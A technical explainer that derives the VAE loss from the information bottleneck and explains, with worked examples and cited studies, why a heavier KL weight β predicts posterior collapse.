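# The information bottleneck view of the variational autoencoder, and why a heavier KL weight predicts collapse

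## The variational autoencoder, its loss and the information bottleneck

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a machine-learning model that compresses each data item, such as an image, into a short list of random numbers and then rebuilds the item from that list. Kingma and Welling introduced the model in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), and VAEs are now part of many image generators and robot controllers.

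Training a VAE minimises a loss with two parts. The first measures how badly the model rebuilds each input from the list of numbers it encodes that input as. The second, the KL term, is a penalty that grows as those numbers depend more closely on the input, and it is multiplied by the KL weight, β. When β is large, training often ends with numbers that carry no information about the input, and the rebuilding half of the model ignores them. Researchers call this posterior collapse, or collapse. The information bottleneck, a principle from information theory that dates from 1999, offers an explanation. β sets how much each unit of information about the input must reduce the rebuilding error to offset the penalty, and if the information in the numbers reduces the error by less than that, training removes it.

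### Encoder, code, decoder and prior

A VAE has two neural networks. The encoder takes an input x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each number in the code z. The model then samples z = μ + sε, where ε is fresh noise from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1). The decoder takes z and returns a probability distribution over inputs. For black-and-white images this can be a probability for each pixel, and for real-valued data it is usually a Gaussian centred on a reconstruction.

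The model also needs a prior, a reference distribution over codes that does not depend on the input. Kingma and Welling used a standard Gaussian in every dimension. To generate a new image, one draws z from the prior and runs only the decoder. This works only if the codes the decoder was trained on look roughly like draws from the prior.

The loss has a statistical origin. Kingma and Welling wanted a model that gives the observed data high probability, that is, a high log-likelihood log p(x). Computing p(x) exactly means adding up the contributions of every possible code, which is out of reach when the decoder is a neural network. They therefore maximised a quantity that can never exceed the log-likelihood:

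log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for the input x, p(z) is the prior, p(x|z) is the decoder's distribution, and E is an average over codes drawn from the encoder. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, defined below, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

Flip the sign, average over the data, and the bound becomes a loss with two terms. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, call them the distortion D, which is the average of −log p(x|z), and the rate R, which is the average KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the prior. With a weight on the second term the loss is

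loss = D + βR

Setting β = 1 gives the original VAE. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) proposed other values in *β-VAE*. They started with the goal of reconstructing the data as well as possible while keeping the KL term under a fixed ceiling, and β is the multiplier that enforces the ceiling. They wanted a disentangled code, where each dimension tracks a single property such as the lighting of a face or the width of a chair. For that they set β above 1, with values ranging from 5 for pictures of chairs to 250 for photographs of celebrities. The negative of the loss is still a lower bound on the log-likelihood when β is above 1, though a looser one, but it is not guaranteed to be a lower bound when β is below 1.

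D and R are both measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), so β sets how many nats of distortion count as much as one nat of rate. At β = 4, raising the rate by one nat lowers the loss only if the distortion falls by more than four nats. With a Gaussian decoder, the distortion is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant, where σ² is the noise variance that the decoder assumes. The value of σ² therefore also affects how many nats a given squared error adds to the distortion.

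### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X with a finite number of outcomes, H(X) is the average of −ln p(x), where p(x) is the probability of outcome x. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325 nats, and a coin with two heads has zero.

The KL divergence from a distribution q to a distribution p is the average of ln(q/p) over outcomes drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The divergence from the nine-in-ten coin to the fair coin is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.368 nats.

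Mutual information, I(X;Z), is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose X is a fair coin toss and Z is a report of the toss that is wrong one time in ten. The report reduces the uncertainty from 0.693 nats to 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.368 nats. This equals the KL divergence just computed because mutual information is the average KL divergence from the distribution of X once Z is known to the distribution of X beforehand. Swapping X and Z doesn't change the mutual information, which is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

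For a VAE the relevant case is a single Gaussian code dimension measured against the standard Gaussian prior. Kingma and Welling give the formula, which in the notation above is

KL = ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

A dimension with mean μ = 0 and standard deviation s = 1 has a KL term of zero. Moving the mean to 1 raises the term to half a nat, and also halving the standard deviation raises it to ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or 0.818 nats. When the dimensions are independent, their KL terms add up. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats each dimension as a noisy communication channel. In this account, a channel has zero capacity when its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1 for every input. It gains capacity only if the means move apart across inputs or the standard deviations shrink, and either change raises the KL term.

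The rate is not quite the same thing as the information in the code. A decomposition by Hoffman and Johnson from 2016, which *S2WTM* (2025), a paper on topic modelling, restates, splits it in two:

R = I(X;Z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. The second term cannot be negative, so the rate is an upper bound on the mutual information. The rate can be positive even when the mutual information is zero. For example, an encoder that outputs μ = 1 and s = 1 for every input has a rate of 0.5 nats but transmits no information about the input. This matters when using a training log to detect collapse.

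### The information bottleneck

Compressing a signal requires choosing which details to keep. In classical rate-distortion theory, the user makes that choice by supplying a distortion function. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) instead proposes introducing a second variable and keeping the details that help to predict it. Let X be the signal, Y the second variable, and Z a compressed code computed from X alone. In one of the paper's examples, X is a recording of speech and Y is its transcript. The transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, so a code can discard most of the recording and keep all of the words.

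In the form that Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, use, the objective is to choose the code that maximises

I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X)

The first term rewards a code for predicting the target. The second penalizes it by β for each nat it retains about the input, whether or not that nat helps predict the target.

Without the second term, the identity code Z = X would always be optimal even though it compresses nothing, because no code computed from X can carry more information about Y than X itself does. For example, images of handwritten digits might have ten equally likely labels and 80 nats of entropy per image. The label carries ln 10, or 2.30 nats. A code that records only the digit has 2.30 nats of information about both the label and the image, so at β = 0.1 its total is 2.07. The identity code also has 2.30 nats about the label but has 80 about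 the image, so its total is −5.70, which is worse than the zero total of an empty code. For continuous data, the identity code has infinitely many nats about the image, so it is not optimal for any positive β.

The information bottleneck leads to the VAE when the variable to predict is the input X instead of a label. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues showed that replacing the two mutual informations in the bottleneck objective with computable bounds then gives the VAE loss with a free β. Kingma and Welling's model is the case β = 1.

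Papers differ in which term of the objective β multiplies. Tishby and colleagues minimized I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y), with β on the prediction term, so β = 0 sends every input to a single point, and the code becomes arbitrarily detailed as β goes to infinity. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) keeps this 1999 form, while the β-VAE literature puts β on the compression term. One convention's β is the reciprocal of the other's, so a value of 100 in a paper that follows Tishby corresponds to a KL weight of 0.01. From here on, a larger β always means more compression.

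### What collapse is and how to measure it

In full collapse the encoder returns the prior for every input, with μ = 0 and s = 1 in every dimension. The rate is zero, z is pure noise, and the decoder does not use it. Partial collapse affects only some dimensions. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) describes it as the more common outcome and distinguishes active dimensions, passive (collapsed) ones, and mixed ones that are active for some inputs and passive for others. Partial collapse is not necessarily a fault, because a code with more dimensions than the data require will leave some of them unused.

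Researchers have not agreed on a definition of posterior collapse. In *Don't Blame the ELBO!*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) complained that nobody had defined or measured collapse consistently. They count a dimension as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior stays below a small threshold ε for all but a small fraction δ of the inputs, with δ set to 1%. *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (2025) compares other definitions. The strictest requires the true distribution of codes given the input to equal the prior exactly, so a code that carries any information about the input would not count as collapsed. Others require only that the KL divergence tend to zero.

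In practice people check three things, and the first is the KL term for each dimension, which training already computes. The rate is an upper bound on the information, so a KL near zero means the code carries almost no information. A positive KL does not guarantee that the code carries information, since the encoder with the constant mean of 1 has a positive KL but carries none. *λ-VAE* (2026) reports that close to the collapsed state the spread s returns to 1 twice as fast as the mean returns to 0, which makes the spread the better early warning.

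The second measure is the number of active units. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, called a code dimension active if the mean that the encoder outputs for it had a variance above 0.01 across the data. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, an ordinary VAE with 50 code dimensions had 19 active ones. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but the variances fell into two widely separated groups. Removing the inactive dimensions changed the log-likelihood on test data by less than 0.06 nats. Clapham and colleagues have since compared the rule with their own criterion, based on the entropy of the means, on 180 trained models from four architectures. The two disagreed on fewer than 1% of dimensions.

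The rule works because a code at the threshold can carry almost no information. If the mean varies across the data with variance v and the encoder adds noise of variance 1, the sampled code can carry at most ½ ln(1 + v) nats, which is about 0.005 nats at the threshold.

Clapham and colleagues also found information in collapsed dimensions that the usual measures miss. After correcting for the difference in scale, they could still decode several underlying properties of the data from these dimensions, including the class label. So a collapsed dimension may hold a very faint copy of real information. This barely affects the ordinary notion of collapse, at least for a VAE. The deeply collapsed means in their models had a standard deviation of about 0.006, and by the formula above, a decoder that reads the noisy sample could receive roughly 0.00002 nats from such a dimension. But "carries no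 information" describes only what gets through the noise, and a researcher who reads the noiseless means may find more than the decoder can use.

The third and most direct test is to keep the trained decoder fixed, replace the code with something uninformative such as zeros, and see whether reconstruction gets worse. Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, ran it on Action Chunking Transformers, a family of robot policies that contain a VAE. The test is especially useful there because the decoder also receives camera images and joint positions, so good predictions alone do not show that it uses the code. On the policy's original benchmark, the sampled code reduced the reconstruction error very little at any nonzero β that Kang tried. The code did help on a different task, pushing an object across a plane, at a β below the policy's default, which shows that the test can detect a useful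 code.

The three measures can disagree, and the clearest diagnoses report all of them. *EVA-Flow* (2026), which describes a model that generates three-dimensional shapes of molecules, reports all three. In three of its four types of chemical environment, the mean KL was about 0.0000015 nats per node of the molecular graph. In the fourth, docking, a few outliers raised the mean, but the median was just as close to zero. No dimension was active by the 0.01 rule, and setting z to zero during generation left every quality metric effectively unchanged.

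## Deriving the VAE loss from the information bottleneck

The bottleneck objective, I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X), contains two mutual informations that nobody can compute in general for images and neural networks. Exact methods existed for discrete variables, such as words, and for jointly Gaussian variables. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi and colleagues replaced each mutual information with a bound that gradient descent can optimise. Both bounds follow from the fact that a KL divergence is never negative.

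### The two bounds

Start with the data, which are pairs of an input x and a target y, and an encoder q(z|x). The code depends on the input alone, so the data and the encoder together settle every other distribution one might want. Two of these matter here. One is q(y|z), the distribution of the target among all the inputs that could have produced the code z. The other is the average code q(z), the distribution of codes over all inputs. Computing either means summing over every possible input, and this is the step that is out of reach. (Here q marks anything that follows from the data and the encoder, and p marks a distribution that the modeller supplies. The letters in the 2016 paper are different.)

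For the prediction term, one can write

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)]

where E averages over the data and the codes. Now put a decoder p(y|z), which is a neural network, in place of q(y|z). For any code z the divergence KL(q(y|z) ‖ p(y|z)) is at least zero. Written out, this means that the average of log q(y|z) is at least as large as the average of log p(y|z), so the swap can only lower the total:

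I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log p(y|z)]

The shortfall is the average of that divergence. If the decoder matched q(y|z) perfectly, the bound would be exact.

The compression term works the same way, except that the intractable distribution is now the average code:

I(Z;X) = E[log q(z|x) − log q(z)]

Put a prior p(z) in place of q(z). Because KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) is at least zero, the average of log p(z) is at most the average of log q(z). This quantity has a minus sign in front of it, so the swap can only raise the total:

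I(Z;X) ≤ E[log q(z|x) − log p(z)] = R

The right-hand side is the rate R, and it exceeds the information by exactly KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)). Multiplying this bound by −β turns it into a lower bound, and adding the two gives

I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X) ≥ H(Y) + E[log p(y|z)] − βR

H(Y) depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. Dropping it and flipping the sign gives the loss to minimise, which is the average of −log p(y|z) plus βR. In practice, training averages over the training set and samples a code for each example using z = μ + sε, as a VAE does.

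Raising a lower bound is a sound way to raise the objective, but here the encoder appears on both sides of the inequality. Training can therefore raise the bound by finding a better code or by finding one that the decoder and prior fit more closely.

When y is a label, this loss trains a classifier. Alemi and colleagues trained one on handwritten digits, and the code lost its information about the class once β passed a critical value.

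### Replacing the label with the input

A VAE has no labels, so the obvious choice is to set Y = X. The exact objective then becomes (1 − β) I(Z;X), which has no trade-off. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei, 2019) points out that every encoder scores the same at β = 1, and that at any other value the best code is either a perfect copy of the input or empty. The paper treats the VAE as a special case of the bottleneck only under extra restrictions, such as a fixed prior, which keep the problem from being trivial.

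Appendix B of the 2016 paper takes another route. Number the training examples from 1 to N and let i be the number of an example picked at random. The objective is to maximise

I(Z;X) − β I(Z;i)

Alemi and colleagues aim for a code that contains as much information as possible about the data while limiting its information about the identity of each example. They took the idea from an earlier information-theoretic objective for clustering.

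The derivation repeats the two bounds. A decoder p(x|z) gives I(Z;X) ≥ H(X) + E[log p(x|z)], which is H(X) − D, where D is the distortion. For the identity term, example i sits at exactly one point x_i, so the distribution of its code is just q(z|x_i). The information I(Z;i) is then the average over examples of KL(q(z|x_i) ‖ q(z)), and putting the prior in place of the average code gives I(Z;i) ≤ R. Together:

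I(Z;X) − β I(Z;i) ≥ H(X) − (D + βR)

The expression in the last bracket is the β-VAE loss. For any β ≥ 0, minimising it maximises a lower bound on the unsupervised bottleneck objective.

The paper's equation 29, which states this result, has "≤" where the two bounds just before it imply "≥", and it omits H(X). The direction matters because a loss that bounded the objective from above would give no reason to expect training to improve the objective. The missing entropy matters less because it is a constant and doesn't affect which model training selects. For discrete data, such as black-and-white images, H(X) is at least zero, so the inequality holds without it. For real-valued data, the corresponding quantity can be negative, and then the inequality needs the term.

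### What each reading takes as given

The formula is the same as in the VAE, but the roles of the distributions change. A VAE starts with a prior p(z) and a decoder p(x|z), which together define a generative model. The encoder approximates that model's true posterior, the distribution of codes given x. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) compares the encoder to mean-field theories in statistical physics, which also replace an intractable distribution with a simpler one. The bottleneck starts with the encoder, which together with the data determines an exact decoder q(x|z) and an exact distribution of codes q(z), averaged over the data. The trained decoder and the prior approximate these.

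The two readings define error differently. In the VAE, the loss at β = 1 differs from the negative log-likelihood by the divergence between the encoder and the true posterior. In the bottleneck, the gap is the decoder's divergence from q(x|z), plus β times the prior's divergence from q(z). The value β = 1 is special in the VAE reading, because the loss is guaranteed to bound the negative log-likelihood only when β is at least 1. In the bottleneck, β is a free choice about how much to compress.

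Premkumar and Lucioni (2026), in *The Diffusion Encoder*, derive a formula that makes the special status of β = 1 concrete. For a fixed decoder and prior, the encoder that minimises the loss is

q*(z|x) ∝ p(z) · p(x|z)^(1/β)

At β = 1 the best encoder is the true posterior. At β = 4 the decoder's probabilities are raised to the power 1/4, which flattens them, so the best encoder stays closer to the prior than the posterior does. A β-VAE with β above 1 therefore does not train its encoder to match the posterior of its own generative model. This matters if the encoder is meant to approximate that posterior, but not if the encoder is the starting point, as it is in the information bottleneck.

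In their toy example, the code z is a standard Gaussian and x is a noisy copy of z². An input near 4 could have come from z = 2 or z = −2, so the posterior has two peaks, which a Gaussian encoder cannot match. The decoder could have represented z² exactly, but after training it was mostly linear in z, because a linear decoder has a Gaussian posterior that the encoder can match. In the VAE view, this is a failed approximation that has damaged the generative model. In the bottleneck view, the decoder has adapted to the encoder as it should, and the problem is that the search covered only Gaussian encoders, when a better code may exist outside that family.

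The readings also differ on collapse. If a VAE's decoder is powerful enough to model the data without the code, and does so, the true posterior equals the prior for every input, and an encoder that returns the prior is a perfect approximation. In the exact bottleneck, the decoder follows from the encoder by Bayes' rule, so it cannot ignore the code. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei conclude that the original bottleneck does not suffer from overly strong decoders, while the trained versions, which learn a decoder alongside the encoder, still do. They are right about the decoder, but this is of limited help to someone building a VAE, because with Y = X and β = 1 the exact objective does not favor an informative code over an empty one either.

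### Bounds on the information in a code

In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi and colleagues put the two bounds into one line:

H − D ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ R

Here H is the entropy of the data. The inequality holds for any encoder, decoder and prior. H − D equals the mutual information when the decoder matches the distribution of data given the code that the encoder implies, and R equals it when the prior matches the encoder's distribution over codes, averaged over the data.

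In the coin example from the previous section, X is a fair toss, Z is a report that is wrong one time in ten, and the mutual information is 0.368 nats. Suppose the decoder uses an error rate of one in four. Its distortion is then 0.398 nats, and H − D is 0.693 − 0.398, or about 0.296. If the prior gives heads a probability of 60%, when half of the reports are heads, the rate is 0.388. The true value lies between 0.296 and 0.388. The lower figure is too low because the decoder's error rate is wrong, and the upper one is too high because the prior's probability is wrong. A better decoder would raise the lower figure without affecting the upper one.

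Because the rate is the information plus KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)), a heavier KL weight β penalises the information in the code and, equally, any mismatch between the average code and the prior. Premkumar and Lucioni accordingly describe the VAE loss as a bottleneck "up to this additional KL term". Lowering the information requires the codes of different inputs to overlap more, which usually makes reconstruction worse. But the mismatch can, at least in principle, go to zero with no loss of information, since the codes of individual inputs can stay distinct while their average matches the prior.

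In *ELBO surgery*, Hoffman and Johnson (2016) measured both parts on 60,000 black-and-white images of handwritten digits, using ordinary VAEs with β = 1. All figures are in nats.

| Code dimensions | KL term | Information | Mismatch with prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
| 20 | 20.2 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

With two latent dimensions, the KL term was almost entirely information, but with ten, 44% of it was mismatch. Hoffman and Johnson took this as a sign that the networks have difficulty making the average code look Gaussian, and suggested more flexible priors. One could instead set the prior equal to the average code, but every evaluation would then need a pass through all the training data, and they warned that this prior could lead to overfitting.

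The information term measures how well the code identifies which of the N training examples produced it, so it can never exceed ln N, which is 11.0 nats for 60,000 examples. Both of the larger models are close to this limit. An encoder that could distinguish far more images than the training set contains would still score at most 11.0, and the rest of its KL term would count as mismatch. Part of the 8.35 nats may therefore reflect the size of the dataset, since 60,000 narrow Gaussians cannot fill a ten-dimensional space evenly.

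Brekelmans, Moyer and colleagues (2019) showed how to penalise the information alone in *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise*. They replaced the encoder's Gaussian noise with noise built from the encodings of other examples. This noise has the same distribution as the average code, which gives the mutual information an exact formula and removes the need for a prior. On test images of digits, distortion plus rate came to 88.8 nats, against 89.8 for an ordinary VAE of the same size. The noise changed along with the penalty, so the gain does not isolate the effect of the mismatch. A model that kept Gaussian noise but learned its prior scored 89.3, which suggests that a better prior alone can provide about half of the one-nat gain.

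### Is the identity of an example different from the example?

If no two training images are identical, the objective in Appendix B reduces on the training set to the trivial (1 − β) I(Z;X), even though its two terms refer to different variables, the data X and the index i. Each index then corresponds to one image and each image to one index. Mutual information does not change when a variable is relabeled one-to-one, so I(Z;X) and I(Z;i) are equal. No code can keep the content of the training images and discard which image it encodes. *Information bottleneck through variational glasses* (2019) uses the same mutual information in both terms of its unsupervised objective, and notes that each example can be regarded as its own class.

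The derivation is still valid because both bounds hold, but it can't be motivated by the idea that β trades useful information about the data against useless information about each example's identity. When β is not 1, any trade-off a trained VAE makes must come from the limits of its encoder, decoder and prior.

The lower bound also becomes very loose on a training set. The entropy of 60,000 distinct, equally likely images is ln 60,000, or 11.0 nats. In Hoffman and Johnson's ten-dimensional model, the distortion works out at 69.8 nats, so H − D is about −59 nats. They measured 10.82 nats of information, so the bound is correct but useless. To make it tight, the decoder would have to learn, for each code, a distribution over only those 60,000 images, which is memorisation. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* avoids this by defining H, D and R over the true distribution the images came from, without using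 the index, and this is the sensible way to read the inequality.

In *The information bottleneck and geometric clustering*, Strouse and Schwab (2017) cluster data points by compressing the index i while keeping information about location x. They show that the method fails if each index corresponds to exactly one location, as Appendix B assumes. Two points at different locations are then infinitely far apart in KL divergence, however close they are in space, so every point ends up in its own cluster. They fix this by smearing each point into a Gaussian of width s. Neighbouring points then overlap, so an index can contain information that the location does not. For two points a distance 2s apart, the index carries 0.69 nats, but a smeared location gives only about 0.34 nats about which point it came from.

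They did not apply this to autoencoders, but it carries over easily when the decoder is Gaussian with a fixed noise variance σ². The encoder receives the clean example x_i, and the decoder predicts the smeared version. The added noise is independent of the code, so it raises the expected squared error by the same amount for every model and changes the training loss only by a constant. Up to that constant, the ordinary β-VAE loss is therefore also the loss for a problem in which an example's identity and its location are different things. If s equals σ, a decoder that reconstructs every example perfectly also makes the lower bound exact. This requires an extra assumption about the distance at which two inputs count as different, and the original derivation gives no basis for choosing that distance.

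### The Markov chain objection

A further objection concerns the initial assumption that the code depends only on the input. Wieczorek and Roth (2020), in *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck*, write this assumption as the chain Z – X – Y, which means that the code and the target are independent given the input. They argue that the neural version also assumes a second chain, X – Z – Y, because its decoder produces the target from the code alone. Requiring both chains severely limits which joint distributions are possible. In the VAE case, where Y = X, the second chain taken literally would mean that the code determines the input completely, so there would be no compression.

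Their answer is that the derivation does not need the first chain. Keeping only X – Z – Y, they show that

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E[log p(y|z)] + I(Y;Z|X) + L(Y;Z|X)

where the average draws the code from the encoder and the target from the data, separately for each input. I(Y;Z|X) is the information that the code and target share once the input is known. L(Y;Z|X) is the same divergence with its two arguments swapped, a quantity called lautum information ("mutual" spelled backwards). Neither can be negative, so dropping them leaves the familiar lower bound, and their sum measures how far the model departs from the first chain. What the bottleneck does need, on their analysis, is weaker: the code must not depend directly on the target. Otherwise the model could simply copy the target into the code.

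How much the objection matters depends on how we interpret the decoder, though the loss is the same either way. If the decoder is the mechanism that generates the target, as Wieczorek and Roth treat it, the conflict between the chains is real and Wieczorek and Roth's identity resolves it. In the 2016 derivation, the decoder only approximates q(y|z), which follows from the data and the encoder. That derivation never assumes the second chain, and the mismatch appears instead as the KL gap between q(y|z) and the decoder.

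## Why a heavier KL weight predicts collapse

The inequality H − D ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ R means that the distortion can never be lower than H − R. In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi and colleagues work out what happens when a model can reach this limit. They assume discrete data, such as black-and-white images, and an encoder, decoder and prior that can each take any form. The lowest distortion at each rate from 0 to H is then

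D = H − R

Substituting this into D + βR gives

loss = H + (β − 1)R

H depends only on the data, so β alone determines the best rate. When β is above 1, every nat of rate adds β − 1 nats to the loss, so the best model has a rate of zero, which is full collapse. When β is below 1, every nat of rate lowers the loss, so the best code records the input exactly. When β is 1, the loss doesn't depend on the rate, so all codes on the line are equally good.

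For example, suppose the images have 80 nats of entropy. At β = 1.01, an empty code has a loss of 80 and an exact copy has a loss of 80.8, so the empty code is better. At β = 0.99, the copy's loss falls to 79.2, so the copy is better. No value of β makes a 40-nat code the unique best choice.

### The two corners of the diagram

With rate on the horizontal axis and distortion on the vertical axis, D = H − R is a diagonal line. The autodecoder is at the top left end, where R = 0 and D = H. Its code is pure noise, and its decoder reproduces the data distribution without using the code. The autoencoder is at the bottom right end, where R = H and D = 0, and its code identifies each image exactly.

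A simple code can reach the points in between by copying the image with probability α and staying blank otherwise. Its rate is αH and its distortion is (1 − α)H. Real models lie above the line. A prior that fits the average code badly moves a model to the right, and a decoder that fits the data badly moves it up.

All the models on the line generate the data perfectly, including the autodecoder, which has collapsed. So in the ideal case, collapse can't be detected from the likelihood or the ELBO.

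Alemi and colleagues showed the tie on a small artificial dataset. A hidden variable takes one of two values with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and each observation is a noisy version of it that carries 0.5 nats of information about the hidden value. Their model was flexible enough to represent either corner. With β = 1 it reproduced the data distribution, but its rate was 0.0002 nats, and dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same result. Since the loss was the same at every rate, the training process must have favoured the empty code.

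They then trained the same model to minimise D + |R − 0.5|, which penalises any departure from a target rate. This required knowing the right target in advance. The rate came out at 0.4999 nats, and the codes formed two clusters containing about 70% and 30% of the data. In theory, this loss also has a tie, because above the target each extra nat of rate adds one nat to the penalty and removes one nat of distortion. Every rate from 0.5 up to H is therefore equally good. Multiplying the penalty by any number above 1 would break the tie.

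### Targets that are a function of the input

With an exact decoder and prior, the VAE loss reduces to the exact bottleneck with Y = X, so the same factor of 1 − β appears in both. The same all-or-nothing behaviour occurs in a wider class of problems. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) studies targets that are a function of the input, Y = f(X), such as the digit that an image shows. No code can have more information about the label than it has about the image, or more than the label's entropy, H(Y). A code that gives the label with probability α and a fixed symbol otherwise reaches the first limit for every α and the second when α = 1. The curve of the best I(Z;Y) against I(Z;X) therefore rises with a slope of exactly 1 until it reaches H(Y), then stays flat.

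Varying β cannot trace this curve. Any β between 0 and 1 gives the corner, where the code contains only the label. Any β above 1 gives the empty code, and at β = 1 every point on the rising part is equally good. *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (2026) attributes this to the weighted sum. Lines of constant objective are straight, so they touch a straight segment either along its whole length or only at one end.

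Kolchinsky and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits, using a network with a two-dimensional code. They found only three kinds of solution. With β = 0, the code had about 8 nats of information about the image. With a small positive β, it formed ten tight clusters, one for each digit, and with a large β it collapsed to a single cluster. The code collapsed at β ≈ 0.45, whereas the theory predicts β = 1. They attributed the difference to practical details, such as the difficulty of the optimisation and errors in estimating the information.

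Their remedy is to square the compression term and maximise

I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X)²

The penalty for an extra nat is now 2β I(Z;X), which grows with the information already in the code. At the best code, this penalty equals the slope of the curve. On the rising part the slope is 1, so the code should hold 1/(2β) nats, up to a maximum of H(Y). In the experiment, the number of clusters fell from ten at β = 0.05 to six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2.

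The squared term controls how much information the code has, but not which information. In one run at β = 0.5, one cluster contained eight of the digits, and the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster. This code has about 0.64 nats, while the formula gives 1 nat. Other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently.

Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, proved that squaring is one case of a general method, which works for any penalty u(I(Z;X)) where u is increasing and strictly convex, so that each extra nat adds more to the penalty than the one before. If the curve is known, an exact formula gives the weight that produces a chosen amount of information. If it isn't, a very steep exponential penalty brings the code close to a chosen amount over a wide range of weights. With a target of 2 bits (1.39 nats) on handwritten digits,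 they got close using many different weights. The ideal VAE curve also has a constant slope, so a convex penalty on the rate would likewise select one rate instead of leaving many tied.

### Why a VAE can keep its code when β is above 1

In the ideal case, a VAE should collapse at any β above 1, but Higgins and colleagues trained useful β-VAEs with values from 5 to 250. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) describes a VAE with eight code dimensions whose KL term fell to zero only when β passed about 22. These models can avoid collapse at β above 1 because their decoders are limited. A limited decoder models the data badly without a code, so the first nat of code can reduce the distortion by much more than one nat.

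Suppose every image has 100 pixels, and half of the images are all black and half are all white. The entropy of the data is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Many VAEs have a decoder that assigns each pixel a probability independently of the others. Without a code, such a decoder does best by making each pixel black with probability one half, which gives a distortion of 100 × 0.693, or 69.3 nats. A code that records the colour has a rate of 0.693 nats and reduces the distortion to zero. Each nat of rate therefore reduces distortion by 100 nats, so the model keeps its code at any β below 100.

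An autoregressive decoder produces the pixels one at a time and can condition each on the earlier ones. Without a code, its distortion is only 0.693 nats, all from the first pixel, because the other pixels match it. The same code therefore saves one nat of distortion per nat of rate, so any β above 1 removes it. Switching to this decoder lowers the collapse point from 100 to 1, even though the data and the code are the same.

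The general criterion follows from comparing the loss with and without a code. Let D(R) be the lowest distortion that a given family of models can reach at rate R, so that D(0) is the best it can do with an empty code. A code with rate R has a lower loss than an empty one when D(R) + βR < D(0), or

β < [D(0) − D(R)] / R

The right-hand side is the average reduction in distortion per nat of rate. The best model uses its code if β is below the largest value of this ratio across all rates, and collapses if β is above it.

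The limit from the start of this section shows when the ratio can be greater than 1. Since D(R) is at least H − R,

[D(0) − D(R)] / R ≤ 1 + [D(0) − H] / R

The difference D(0) − H measures how badly the decoder models the data on its own. If the difference is zero, as in the ideal case, the ratio cannot exceed 1. In the example with independent pixels, the difference is 68.6 nats, so the ratio can be as high as 1 + 68.6/0.693 = 100. The code that records the colour achieves this maximum.

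Many rate-distortion curves are convex, so each added nat of rate reduces distortion less than the one before. The ratio of distortion removed to rate used is then largest as R approaches 0, so the collapse point is the steepness of the curve at R = 0. For jointly Gaussian variables, the bottleneck curve is also steepest at the start, as *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) shows. If β is below the collapse point, the best model lies where the curve's steepness equals β, and raising β moves it towards zero rate. Training one model at several values of β therefore traces out its curve, as *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* (2026) does.

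Alemi and colleagues write the relation as β = ∂D/∂R. Distortion falls as the rate rises, so this derivative is negative and the formula should be β = −∂D/∂R.

The curve of a particular family of models may not be convex, in which case its initial slope can be misleading. Suppose the distortion is 100 nats with no code, 99 at a rate of 1 nat, and 85 at a rate of 5 nats. The first nat of rate reduces distortion by only 1 nat, but five nats reduce it by 15, or 3 per nat. At β = 2 the losses are 100, 101 and 95, so the five-nat code is best. But a model that starts with an empty code and changes in small steps has to pass through models with higher loss to reach it, and training may leave it collapsed. The criterion describes the best model in a family, so training can still collapse at a β where the criterion predicts an informative code.

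### Learning thresholds when the target is a label

Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, asked the same question about codes that predict a label. Their β multiplies the prediction term, so β below is the reciprocal of theirs. The best code is empty when β exceeds the largest I(Z;Y)/I(Z;X) that any code can reach. This ratio has the same form as the VAE criterion, with information about the label replacing the saving in distortion. It cannot exceed 1 because a code cannot contain more information about the label than about the input. The VAE's ratio can exceed 1 because the distortion also includes the errors of a limited decoder.

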